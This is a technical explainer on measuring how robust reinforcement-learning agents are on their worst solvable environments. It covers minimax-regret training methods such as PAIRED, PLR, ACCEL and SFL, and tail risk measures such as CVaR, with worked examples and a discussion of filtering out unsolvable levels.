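# Evaluating reinforcement-learning agents on their worst solvable environments: risk measures and robustness

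## Levels, success rates and the claim of robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. A simulator can usually produce many variants of one task, such as mazes with the walls in different places, and an agent that succeeds in nearly all of them may still fail in a few that a better agent would complete. The average score doesn't show this, because an agent that fails every attempt at one maze in fifty and always completes the rest averages 98%, the same as an agent that fails one attempt in fifty in every maze.

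Since 2020, a line of research has trained agents specifically to avoid such failures. In theory, under certain conditions, the trained agent will complete every environment that any agent could complete. Testing this requires a different evaluation from the usual average success rate. Evaluators sample many environments, remove the impossible ones, find those where the agent does worst, and report its success rate on them.

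### The maze and its vocabulary

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained agents in a maze task that many later papers reuse. The maze is a 15 × 15 grid of tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles for the agent's starting point, a goal and up to 50 pieces of wall. The agent observes only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and the direction it faces. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, for instance after 250 steps.

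A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Here it is a neural network with a memory, because a single 5 × 5 view rarely shows where in the maze the agent is. During training, the network gives each action a probability and the agent samples an action from those probabilities, so two episodes in the same maze can end differently.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Samvelyan (2024) explains in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that a γ near 1 gives weight to distant consequences, while a γ near 0 makes the agent short-sighted. The maze gives a single reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T when the agent reaches the goal, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the time limit. Before discounting, an agent that reaches the goal on step 50 of 250 receives 0.82, one that reaches it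 on the last step receives 0.1, and one that never reaches it receives 0.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) call one concrete configuration of an environment a level. In the maze, a level is one arrangement of walls, start and goal. A policy's success rate on a level is the probability p that it reaches the goal in an episode. Evaluators estimate p by running repeated episodes, so reaching the goal in seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. A high success rate does not guarantee a high return, because a policy that reaches the goal reliably but slowly has p = 1 and a mediocre return.

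Formally, this setting is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, a model that Dennis and colleagues introduced. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process describes a single environment: its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, what the agent observes in each state, the rewards and the discount factor. The underspecified version describes a family of environments by adding a set Θ of free parameters. Each value θ in Θ gives one complete environment. In the maze, each θ is a layout. Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change at every time step, which suits cases such as shifting forces on a robot's joints, but for a maze θ stays the same throughout the episode.

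Θ determines which levels are possible, and a separately chosen level distribution determines how often each one appears. Scattering walls uniformly at random, for example, will seldom produce a maze with long corridors and dead ends, although the family includes such mazes. In unsupervised environment design (UED), an algorithm chooses the levels on which an agent trains, instead of a person specifying the distribution in advance.

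### Three aims of training

Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ. The most familiar aim is to maximise the average of V(π, θ) over the level distribution. A more cautious aim is to maximise the worst-case return, which is the minimum of V(π, θ) over all θ. A third option uses regret, the best return achievable on a level minus the policy's return there. A minimax-regret policy minimises its largest regret over all levels.

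Dennis and colleagues connect these aims to old rules from decision theory for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Averaging uniformly over the possibilities is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximising the worst case is Wald's maximin rule, and minimax regret comes from Savage.

The difference between worst-case return and regret matters most when some levels are impossible. Suppose that success pays 1 and failure pays 0, and that a half-trained policy faces three levels, with figures invented for illustration:

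| Level | Best achievable return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard but solvable | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Impossible (goal walled in) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An adversary is an algorithm that picks levels against the agent. If it is rewarded for lowering the agent's return, it picks the level with the walled-in goal, because a return of 0 is lower than 0.2. The agent then learns nothing, because every action on that level gives the same return. Worst-case return also fails to rank policies here, because a policy that masters the hard level still has a worst-case return of 0, the same as one that never moves.

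An adversary that maximises regret picks the hard level instead. The impossible level has zero regret, since no policy could have done better there. Once the policy improves on the hard level, its regret there falls, and the adversary moves to the level where regret is now highest.

Training on the average would also reward progress on the hard level, but only in proportion to how often that level appears. Here it is one level in three. If it were one in a thousand, mastering it would add less than a thousandth to the average.

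Dennis and colleagues saw the worst-case problem in an experiment with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. An adversary applied extra torque to the robot's joints, and over 300 rounds of training the experimenters raised its maximum strength from a tenth of the agent's to equal the agent's. At full strength, the adversary that minimised return could make the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. An adversary trained on regret kept the task feasible.

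### The result about solvable levels

In their central theorem, Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, the reward for every outcome must fall into one of two bands, S_min to S_max for successes and F_min to F_max for failures, and the gap between the bands, S_min − F_max, must be wider than either band. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible.

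Let C be the gap between the success and failure bands, and consider the policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On those levels its return is in the success band, so its regret is at most the width of that band, which is less than C. On an impossible level every policy's return is in the failure band, so this policy's regret is again less than C. A minimax-regret policy's largest regret can be no higher, so it is also less than C. But a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so a minimax-regret policy never fails on a solvable level.

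Neither of the rival aims has this property, and Dennis and colleagues give a counterexample for each. The counterexample for the average has five levels, and any score from 75 to 100 counts as success. One steady policy scores 75 on every level. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, which is a different level for each policy. The steady policy averages 75 and the others 80, so maximising the average selects a policy that fails on a solvable level. Reweighting the levels does not help, because under any weights at least one of the five flawed policies averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, because its maximum regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

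The counterexample for worst-case return needs only two levels. One policy scores 0 on both. Another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, which no policy can solve. Ranking the policies by worst-case return puts the first one higher, even though it never succeeds, because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1.

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure satisfies the first condition trivially, since both bands have zero width. The maze reward does not, because successes range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a band about 0.9 wide, while the gap down to failure is only 0.1. With such a reward, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the best achievable return is 0.95 on a short level and 0.3 on a long one, and only two policies are available. A thorough policy finds both goals but is slow on the short level and earns 0.5 there, so its maximum regret is 0.45. A hasty policy is perfect on the short level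 but never finds the goal on the long one, so its maximum regret is 0.3. Minimax regret therefore selects the hasty policy, even though it fails on a solvable level.

The second condition is harder to check, and it can fail when the agent observes only part of its environment. Suppose a corridor forks, with the goal to the left in one level and to the right in another. The agent cannot tell which level it is in and has time to explore only one branch. Each level is solvable, but no single policy solves both reliably. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the best compromise is to choose each branch with probability 0.5, which leaves an expected regret of 0.5 on each level.

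The fork also affects performance on other levels. Any policy whose regret stays at or below 0.5 everywhere counts as a minimax-regret policy, including one that fails half the time in ordinary mazes it could have mastered. Nothing in the training game favors one of these policies over another, and once the game has converged, the agent stops improving on levels that the adversary no longer proposes. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

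Later papers tend to state the result without its conditions. For example, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that at equilibrium the agent would be "capable of solving all solvable environments". This fairly summarizes what the field hopes for, and a worst-case evaluation ought to test this claim.

### Five ways of choosing training levels

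The published comparisons mostly involve the same five methods.

- Domain randomisation (DR) trains on levels drawn at random, without selection.
- PAIRED, short for protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design, is the method of Dennis and colleagues: an adversary builds levels and earns as its reward the return of a second agent, the antagonist, minus the return of the agent in training, the protagonist.
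- Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores each by an estimate of how much the agent could still gain there, and returns most often to the high scorers.
- ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, makes small edits to levels with high estimated regret, such as adding or removing a few walls, and keeps the edited versions whose estimated regret is also high.
- Sampling for learnability (SFL), which Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *No Regrets* (2024), runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and trains largely on those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), a quantity that peaks when the agent succeeds half the time.

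PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL train on approximations of regret, because computing true regret would require already having the best policy for every level. PAIRED uses the antagonist as a stand-in for the best policy. PLR and ACCEL score a level by how far the agent's actual returns exceed the returns it predicted.

Rutherford and colleagues tested these stand-ins for regret in a simulator of robot navigation. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%, and computed two common regret estimates on each. One estimate had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered also received high priority. They suspect that the agent, which sees little of its surroundings, predicts its own return badly. The analysis covers one trained policy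 in one simulator, so the results may not generalize. But it shows that a method designed to prioritize high-regret levels can spend much of its training on levels from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

### Whether training gets there

Even a perfect measure of regret would leave a gap between the theorem and a trained agent, because the theorem describes minimax-regret policies but gives no procedure for finding one. For that, Dennis and colleagues rely on a second result, about the game that PAIRED sets up. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary reach one, and the antagonist and the adversary together form a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy. Without that coordination, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as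 the antagonist on every level at equilibrium, which guarantees little if the antagonist is poor.

The guarantees for the other regret-based methods also depend on reaching equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues proved that a variant of PLR that updates the policy only on replayed levels has minimax regret at equilibrium, and ACCEL inherits this guarantee.

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) object that training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, and that PAIRED in particular is unlikely to reach it. The original analysis treats the agent as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies, so that a payoff table describes the whole game. In practice, both the agent and the adversary are neural networks whose weights change in small steps during training. The objective is neither convex in the minimising player's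 weights nor concave in the maximising player's, so the minimax theorem behind the original proof no longer applies, and there is little theory to suggest that such training converges. Dennis and colleagues had themselves noted that learning with several agents may not converge.

Monette and colleagues offer a partial fix. Their adversary is a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of levels, with a bonus for keeping the distribution spread out. They prove that this version converges to a first-order equilibrium, where neither side can gain appreciably by a small step along its gradient. Because this guarantee is local, a policy can reach such an equilibrium and still fail on a solvable level if solving it would require a large change in behaviour. In their experiments, they also relaxed some of the proof's assumptions, because agents trained strictly by the theory performed worse.

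So the theory cannot certify any particular trained agent. Whether an agent completes the solvable levels is something to measure.

### Hand-designed test levels

The usual test, introduced in the PAIRED paper, measures how often trained agents complete a handful of hand-drawn levels kept out of training. Dennis and colleagues used a simple four-room layout, three harder levels named 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, and easier tests that changed only the number of walls. For each method, they trained five agents from different random starts and gave each agent ten attempts per level. PAIRED agents completed Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a worst-case adversary completed them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and DR agents completed neither. Jiang and colleagues did the same kind of test with human-designed mazes and with Formula 1 tracks in a car-racing simulator.

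These results are good evidence that PAIRED beats its rivals on long mazes, but they fall far short of the promise of completing every solvable level. Some agents completed Labyrinth and Maze, so both are solvable, yet most attempts failed. The theorem covers only levels in Θ, and a hand-drawn maze may need more than the 50 walls that the training adversary could place, so these failures do not refute it.

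Rutherford and colleagues make two objections to this kind of test. One is that the levels are arbitrary. Somebody drew them, and success on a few is weak evidence of performance in general. The choice of levels can also influence training. Dennis and colleagues selected the settings for their transfer experiments on a validation set that included a different maze, a different labyrinth and a layout of nine rooms, which favours settings that suit levels of that style.

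Their other objection concerns the claim of robustness. UED is supposed to produce agents that perform well even on their worst solvable levels, but a fixed list of levels isn't chosen to find those. People design mazes that look hard to people, whereas an agent's worst level might be a nearly empty room in which it circles forever. Two agents trained by different methods will probably also have different worst levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore propose sampling a large set of random solvable levels and reporting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is each agent's mean success rate on the fraction of those levels where it does worst. This requires a way to determine which levels are solvable.

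Papers from 2026 still rely on hand-designed levels. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with DR, PLR, SFL and ACCEL in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles. They measured transfer to unfamiliar tasks by the agents' solve rate on human-designed puzzles held out of training. They also measured the agents' return on generated puzzles.

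In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) introduce PATH, a method that trains on sequences of increasingly difficult levels. They measure what they call robustness on ten hand-crafted mazes, and generalisation on 1,000 random layouts. Every method solved about 95% or more of the random layouts (DR 95.0%, ACCEL 97.6%, PLR 97.7% and PATH 99.4%). On the hand-crafted mazes, PATH averaged up to 98%, while ACCEL and PLR fell to around 80%. The hand-crafted mazes evidently revealed weaknesses that were barely visible in the average over random layouts. But ten mazes cannot show how common such weaknesses are among solvable levels, or whether PATH has others that these mazes don't test.

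## Average, worst-case and tail measures of success

An evaluator can find out how common an agent's weaknesses are by drawing solvable levels θ at random from the level distribution. For a fixed policy, the success rate p(θ) is then a random variable, because it depends on which level is drawn. Four common measures each summarise it in a single number.

- The mean, E[p(θ)], is the average success rate over the level distribution.
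- The minimum is the lowest success rate on any level that the distribution can produce.
- The α-quantile, q_α, is the smallest value x such that at least a fraction α of levels have a success rate of x or lower. With 100 equally likely levels sorted from worst to best, the 5% quantile is the success rate on the fifth. Its name in finance is value at risk.
- The conditional value at risk at α, or CVaR, is the mean success rate over the worst fraction α of levels.

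These definitions treat p(θ) as known exactly. In practice evaluators estimate it from a limited number of episodes, which introduces errors of its own.

CVaR comes from finance, where the random quantity is usually a loss. Because high success rates are good, the financial formulas need their signs reversed. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) also labels the tail differently, using a probability level β that is commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. A β of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of outcomes, which corresponds to α = 0.05 for success rates.

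### An example with 100 levels

Suppose a test has 100 equally likely levels. Policy A always completes 95 of them and never completes the other five. Policy B completes each level in 90% of attempts.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10% quantile | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 0.9 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0 | 0.9 |

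A has the higher mean. It also has the higher 10% quantile, because it always completes its tenth-worst level, and this would still be true if it failed on nine levels instead of five. Lowering α from 10% to 5% moves A's quantile from the top of the scale to 0, because its fifth-worst level is one of the five it fails.

CVaR changes gradually with α. A's worst ten levels are the five it never completes and five that it always completes, so its CVaR at α = 10% is 0.5. For any α of at least 5%, A's CVaR is 1 − 0.05/α, which is about 0.17 at 6%, 0.8 at 25% and 0.9 at 50%. B therefore has the higher CVaR for every α below one half, and A has the higher CVaR for every α above it. Since the ranking can depend on α, it helps to report CVaR for a range of α values, as Rutherford and colleagues do.

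### Exact definitions

The phrase "the worst 10% of levels" is ambiguous when levels tie. A has 95 levels tied at 1, and any five of them could fill the last places among the worst ten. The choice does not affect the average, but a general formula has to handle it. One formula averages the quantiles below α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du

For A at 10%, q_u is 0 for u up to 0.05 and 1 from there to 0.1. The integral is therefore 0.05, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.5. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that this quantity varies continuously with α for any distribution with a finite average loss, even one with ties. They reverse its sign so that it measures a loss, and call it expected shortfall.

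Some papers instead write CVaR as a conditional mean, E[p(θ) | p(θ) ≤ q_α]. The two formulas agree for continuous distributions but can differ widely when there are ties. A's 10% quantile is 1, so the conditional mean covers all 100 levels and is 0.95 instead of 0.5. Ties are hard to avoid in this kind of test, since ten episodes per level allow only eleven different estimates. Sorting the N levels by success rate and averaging the lowest αN avoids the problem.

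Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula finds CVaR by optimising over a threshold t. For a loss ℓ, it is the minimum over t of t + E[(ℓ − t)₊]/(1 − β), where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing ℓ by −p(θ) and 1 − β by α, then reversing the sign of the result, gives the version for success rates:

CVaR_α = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[(t − p(θ))₊] }

The expression takes a threshold t and subtracts a penalty, which is 1/α times the average shortfall below t. If t rises by a small amount ε, the first term grows by ε and the penalty grows by ε/α times the fraction of levels below t. These increases are equal when that fraction is α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile.

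For A, the average shortfall below any t between 0 and 1 is 0.05t. At α = 10% the expression equals t − 0.5t, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at t = 1. At α = 5% it equals t − t = 0, so every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same CVaR of 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps. Acerbi and Tasche show that the formula matches the average of quantiles even when the distribution has jumps.

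The threshold form doesn't require finding the quantile first. This is useful for choosing among portfolios, because t and the portfolio can be optimised together, often as a linear program. Sorting is simpler for scoring one finished policy on a sample of levels.

At α = 1, the quantile formula averages all the quantiles and gives the mean. As α shrinks towards 0, it covers only the lowest quantiles and tends to the minimum. With 100 equally likely levels, CVaR equals the minimum when α is 1% or less. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes the limit more precisely as the essential infimum, the lowest value after setting aside outcomes of probability zero. A maze layout that the generator never produces doesn't affect this limit, so it can be higher than the true worst case over all of Θ.

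### CVaR as a worst-case change of levels

CVaR at α is also the lowest mean success rate that an adversary could produce by changing how often each level appears. The adversary cannot make any level more than 1/α times as likely as it was in the test.

With 100 equally likely levels, each has probability 0.01. At α = 10%, the adversary can raise a level's probability to at most 0.1. To lower the mean success rate as much as possible, it puts 0.1 on each of the ten worst levels. The mean is then the average success rate on those ten levels, which is the CVaR at 10%. When α = 1, the adversary cannot change anything, so the CVaR is the mean over all levels. When α is 1% or below, it can put all the probability on the single worst level.

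A short argument from the threshold formula covers the general case. Let w(θ) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of level θ. Each factor lies between 0 and 1/α, and E[w(θ)] = 1 so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The new mean success rate is E[w(θ)p(θ)]. For any threshold t,

p(θ) ≥ t − (t − p(θ))₊

Multiplying both sides by w(θ) and averaging gives

E[w(θ)p(θ)] ≥ t − E[w(θ)(t − p(θ))₊] ≥ t − (1/α) E[(t − p(θ))₊]

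where the last step uses the cap on w. No permitted change can therefore push the mean below the threshold expression, whatever t is, and so it cannot push the mean below CVaR. An adversary reaches CVaR exactly by applying the factor 1/α to the worst fraction α of levels and 0 to the rest, with an intermediate factor for ties at the boundary.

The same cap holds for any random outcome, and *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it to define CVaR over returns. Reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly applied the reweighting form within an episode. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that the CVaR of an agent's cost equals its expected cost under the worst modelling errors that fit a given budget. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on this result. In that setting,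 the adversary has one budget for the whole trajectory rather than a new one at each time step.

When CVaR is calculated over levels, its reweighting form gives a conditional guarantee. If a policy's CVaR at 10% is 0.5, its mean success rate is at least 0.5 in any setting that uses the same levels and makes none of them more than ten times as common. The guarantee doesn't cover settings with levels that never appear in the test, or settings where some levels become much more common. For example, mazes with long corridors might make up one test level in a thousand but a third of the levels in actual use, an increase of more than 300 times.

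### Coherence

Banks and regulators long measured risk by quantiles, and much of the case for CVaR began as a criticism of that practice. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For a success score, where higher is better, the properties are as follows.

- If one policy succeeds at least as often as another on every level, its score is at least as high.
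- Adding a constant to every success rate adds the same constant to the score.
- Multiplying every success rate by a positive constant multiplies the score by that constant.
- The score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores. For risks the inequality is reversed, and the property is called subadditivity: two portfolios held together are never riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

Quantiles satisfy the first three properties but not the fourth. Embrechts and Wang identify this as the key difference between value at risk and coherent measures such as expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two bonds that never default together. If each has a 3% chance of losing 100, each bond's value at risk at the 5% level is 0, since 3% is less than 5%. An investor who holds both has a 6% chance of losing 100, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. Expected shortfall at 5%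 is 60 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 120.

The average of two policies' success rates on a level is the success rate of an agent that flips a coin before each episode to choose between them, whereas their sum has no obvious meaning. Suppose the first policy always fails on three of 100 levels, the second always fails on three different ones, and each always completes the rest. The 5% quantile is 1 for each policy but 0.5 for the combination, which has a success rate of 0.5 on six levels. By this measure, mixing two apparently faultless policies creates a serious weakness. CVaR at 5% rises from 0.4 for each policy, whose worst five levels are three failures and two successes, to 0.5 for the combination.

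The reweighting form explains why CVaR always behaves this way. For any one choice of level probabilities, the combination's mean is the average of the two policies' means. Under the probabilities that are worst for the combination, each policy's mean is at least its own CVaR, so the combination's CVaR is at least the average of the two policies' CVaRs.

This matters less for testing agents than for managing a bank, because evaluators seldom combine policies. A more practical objection to the quantile is that it does not depend on how bad the results below the cut-off are. If A completed its five bad levels 80% of the time instead of never, its 10% quantile would still be 1, while its CVaR at 10% would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Coherence also does not help in choosing α, since the mean and the minimum are coherent too.

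### Risk over levels and risk over episodes

The definitions above apply CVaR to levels, ranked by success rate. An evaluator could instead pool the episodes from all levels, score each as 1 or 0, and take the worst fraction.

Ranking episodes instead of levels can change which policy scores higher. Policy B has a success rate of 0.9 on every level, so its CVaR at 10% over levels is 0.9, which is higher than policy A's. But a tenth of B's pooled episodes are failures, and these are the worst 10%, so its CVaR over episodes is 0. Policy A fails in 5% of its pooled episodes, so half of its worst 10% are failures and its CVaR over episodes is 0.5.

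With pass/fail outcomes, the pooled version contains no new information. If the mean success rate is m, a fraction 1 − m of episodes fail, and the pooled CVaR is

max(0, 1 − (1 − m)/α)

which depends only on m and α. Like the mean, it cannot distinguish concentrated failures from scattered ones. The pooled figure is also never higher than the figure over levels. In the reweighting picture, an adversary who picks individual episodes can do everything that one who picks levels can do, and can also single out the unlucky attempts on a good level.

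The difference matters when an agent can retry a level. If its success probability p is 0.9, it succeeds at least once in two independent attempts with probability 0.99, but if p = 0, more attempts don't help. Level risk captures this kind of persistent weakness, which an agent that completes every solvable level can't have.

Episode risk is the better choice when a single bad attempt does lasting harm. Godbout and Durand give the example of choosing a surgical path to an organ, where a route too close to an artery or a nerve endangers the patient. The outcomes there are graded, so the tail of the return contains information that the mean lacks. Much of the work on risk in reinforcement learning addresses this problem by seeking a policy that maximises the CVaR of the return, usually in one environment.

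Such policies are difficult to find. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that updates the risk level at each step of an episode, but according to Godbout and Durand, later researchers found cases where it returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand trace the failure to the step-by-step calculation, which can overestimate a policy's true CVaR. They also construct an environment in which no single policy of this type is optimal at every initial risk level. Scoring a finished policy over environment levels avoids these difficulties because the level is drawn once, at the start, so the calculation doesn't have to be broken into steps.

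Level risk can also serve as a training objective. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) uses CVaR over tasks as the objective in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent must adapt to a task without being told which one it is. According to the paper, no earlier work in meta-reinforcement learning had used this objective. The method deliberately samples high-risk tasks during training.

### Risk across training runs and rollouts

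Reinforcement learning has a further source of variation, because training the same method again from a different seed can produce a much better or worse agent. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed a set of metrics for this and related kinds of unreliability. Some measure dispersion, the width of the middle of a distribution. The four that measure risk all use CVaR, each on a different quantity:

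- the change in performance from one evaluation to the next during training, to catch sudden drops;
- the fall from the best performance so far, to catch slower declines;
- the final performance of separate training runs, to show how bad an unlucky run can be;
- the performance of repeated rollouts of one fixed policy, where a rollout may be an episode or a set number of steps.

Chan and colleagues applied the metrics to five algorithms on simulated control tasks and to four variants of deep Q-learning on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable, so a ranking by typical performance could not replace a ranking by risk. They define CVaR as the conditional mean, the formula that gives 0.95 for policy A. This choice of formula makes little difference for finely graded scores, but anyone applying their definition to success rates would have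 to change it.

The rollout metric is still in use. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares reward functions for agents that defend simulated computer networks, measuring how many machines the attacker compromises. It reports both the average and the tail at 5%, based on 25 independent training runs per setting and 1,000 evaluation episodes for the final policies. Sparse rewards, given only for a few important outcomes such as keeping every machine safe, produced more effective and lower-risk policies when they matched the defender's goal and the agent received them often enough.

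The main experiments used a line of machines with a fixed size and entry point, and an attacker that followed a fixed, partly random strategy. Each setting was therefore close to a single level repeated many times. The tail reflects bad luck within one network, so an agent could do well on it and still have a serious weakness in networks of another shape.

Averaging over training runs before computing CVaR can also hide failures when different agents fail on different levels. Suppose a method produces 20 agents from 20 seeds, and each agent always completes 95 of 100 levels and never completes the other five, with a different five for every agent. Averaging over the agents first gives a success rate of 0.95 on every level, and so a CVaR at 5% of 0.95, even though each agent's own CVaR at 5% is 0. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by computing CVaR separately for each seed and then averaging,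 which measures how a typical agent performs on its weakest levels. An evaluator worried about an unlucky training run would also need to look at the lowest per-seed score.

### Tails of regret

A low success rate may reflect a bad policy or a hard level. Regret separates the two by measuring how far the policy falls short of the best possible performance on the same level. The tail measure of regret is its mean over the fraction α of levels where it is highest. As α tends to 0, this mean becomes the maximum regret, which minimax-regret training aims to minimise.

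*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) uses a choice between two routes to show that the tails of outcome and regret can favour different decisions. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B′ takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 5 minutes the other 10%, when a fast tunnel is open.

| | Route A | Route B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, normal conditions | 30 | 40 |
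| Travel time, tunnel open | 30 | 5 |
| Regret, normal conditions | 0 | 10 |
| Regret, tunnel open | 25 | 0 |
| Mean travel time in the worst 10% | 30 | 40 |
| Mean regret in the worst 10% | 25 | 10 |

A driver who fears a long journey should take route A, while one who fears missing a much better option should take B′. The choices differ because the two measures have different worst cases. A's regret is high only when the tunnel is open, but its travel time is no longer on those days than on any other. In another of their examples, where the alternative to A normally takes 20 minutes but on rare occasions takes 60, A is better on both measures.

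Among solvable levels, those with the highest regret are usually those with the lowest success rate. If some policy could complete a level every time, the best achievable success rate there is 1, so regret is 1 minus the agent's success rate, p(θ). When this holds for every level, the CVaR of regret is 1 minus the CVaR of success. Rutherford and colleagues use 1 − p as regret in an oracle method that trains only on solvable levels and ranks them by how often the agent fails. They study only deterministic environments with two outcomes, where regret most reliably equals 1 − p.

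The identity no longer holds when chance limits what any policy can do. Suppose gusts of wind limit the best possible policy to a success rate of 0.5 on one level, where the tested policy achieves 0.45. On a calm level, the best possible rate is 1 and the tested policy achieves 0.6. The tested policy succeeds less often on the windy level, but its regret there is only 0.05, compared with 0.4 on the calm level. The calm level therefore leaves more room for improvement, but the success rate of 0.45 is the relevant measure for deciding whether to deploy the agent in high wind.

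When the agent cannot see which level it is in, as in the forked corridor, failures that no single policy could avoid still raise its regret and lower its measured success.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often will the agent succeed if the levels resemble the test? | Mean success rate |
| Does it fail on any level in a complete, fixed list? | Minimum |
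| Does it reach a required success rate on at least 95% of levels? | 5% quantile |
| How often does it succeed on the levels where it is weakest? | CVaR of success over levels |
| How bad are its worst individual attempts? | CVaR of return over episodes |
| How bad could another run of the same training method be? | CVaR across training runs |
| How much better could it do on the levels where it falls furthest short? | CVaR of regret over levels |

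The minimum works better for a list of known levels than for a random sample. As an evaluator draws more levels, the lowest success rate in the sample can only fall or stay the same, so minimums from studies with different sample sizes are not comparable. CVaR at a fixed α has a definite value for the level distribution, and larger samples give closer estimates of it.

There is no general rule for choosing α. One approach, based on the reweighting form, is to estimate how much more common the difficult levels might become in use and set 1/α to that factor. The drawback of a small α is that fewer levels determine the score. With 10,000 levels, the CVaR at 1% is the average over the worst 100.

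A small α also makes the score more sensitive to levels wrongly classified as solvable. If 1% of the levels in a test are impossible, they lower the mean by at most 0.01 but make the CVaR at 1% zero for every policy.

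## Deciding which levels are solvable

Every policy scores 0 on an impossible level, so even a few such levels can fill the tail that CVaR averages. Evaluators who report CVaR therefore need a solvability filter, which removes impossible levels before scoring.

### How impossible levels distort a tail

Suppose a share u of the test levels is impossible and an evaluator scores all the levels together. If α is no larger than u, impossible levels alone fill the tail and the CVaR is 0. If α is larger than u, the tail contains every impossible level plus a further share α − u of the test, which consists of the policy's worst solvable levels. Solvable levels make up 1 − u of the test, so these are the worst (α − u)/(1 − u) of them. The impossible levels add nothing to the total, which gives

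CVaR at α over all levels = ((α − u)/α) × CVaR at (α − u)/(1 − u) over solvable levels

A solvable level that the policy never completes also scores 0, so ranking it before or after the impossible levels makes no difference.

For example, suppose 300 of a test's 10,000 levels are impossible, and the policy's success rate averages 0.6 on the 200 worst solvable levels and is 0.8 on each of the next 285. The worst 5% of all levels are the 300 impossible ones and the 200 worst solvable ones, so the CVaR at 5% is 200 × 0.6/500 = 0.24. With the impossible levels removed, the worst 5% are 485 of the remaining 9,700 levels, and the CVaR is (200 × 0.6 + 285 × 0.8)/485, or about 0.72.

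The first factor in the formula, (α − u)/α, is the same for every policy and is the highest score any policy could get.

| Impossible levels | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The second factor can change the ranking of policies, because it is computed over a smaller tail than the evaluator intended. Policy A from the previous section always completes 95% of levels and never completes the rest, while policy B completes every level in 90% of attempts. At α = 55%, A scores slightly higher, with 0.909 against 0.9. If the evaluator adds impossible levels until they make up a fifth of the test, the second factor covers only the worst 44% of solvable levels, and B scores higher, with 0.573 against 0.564.

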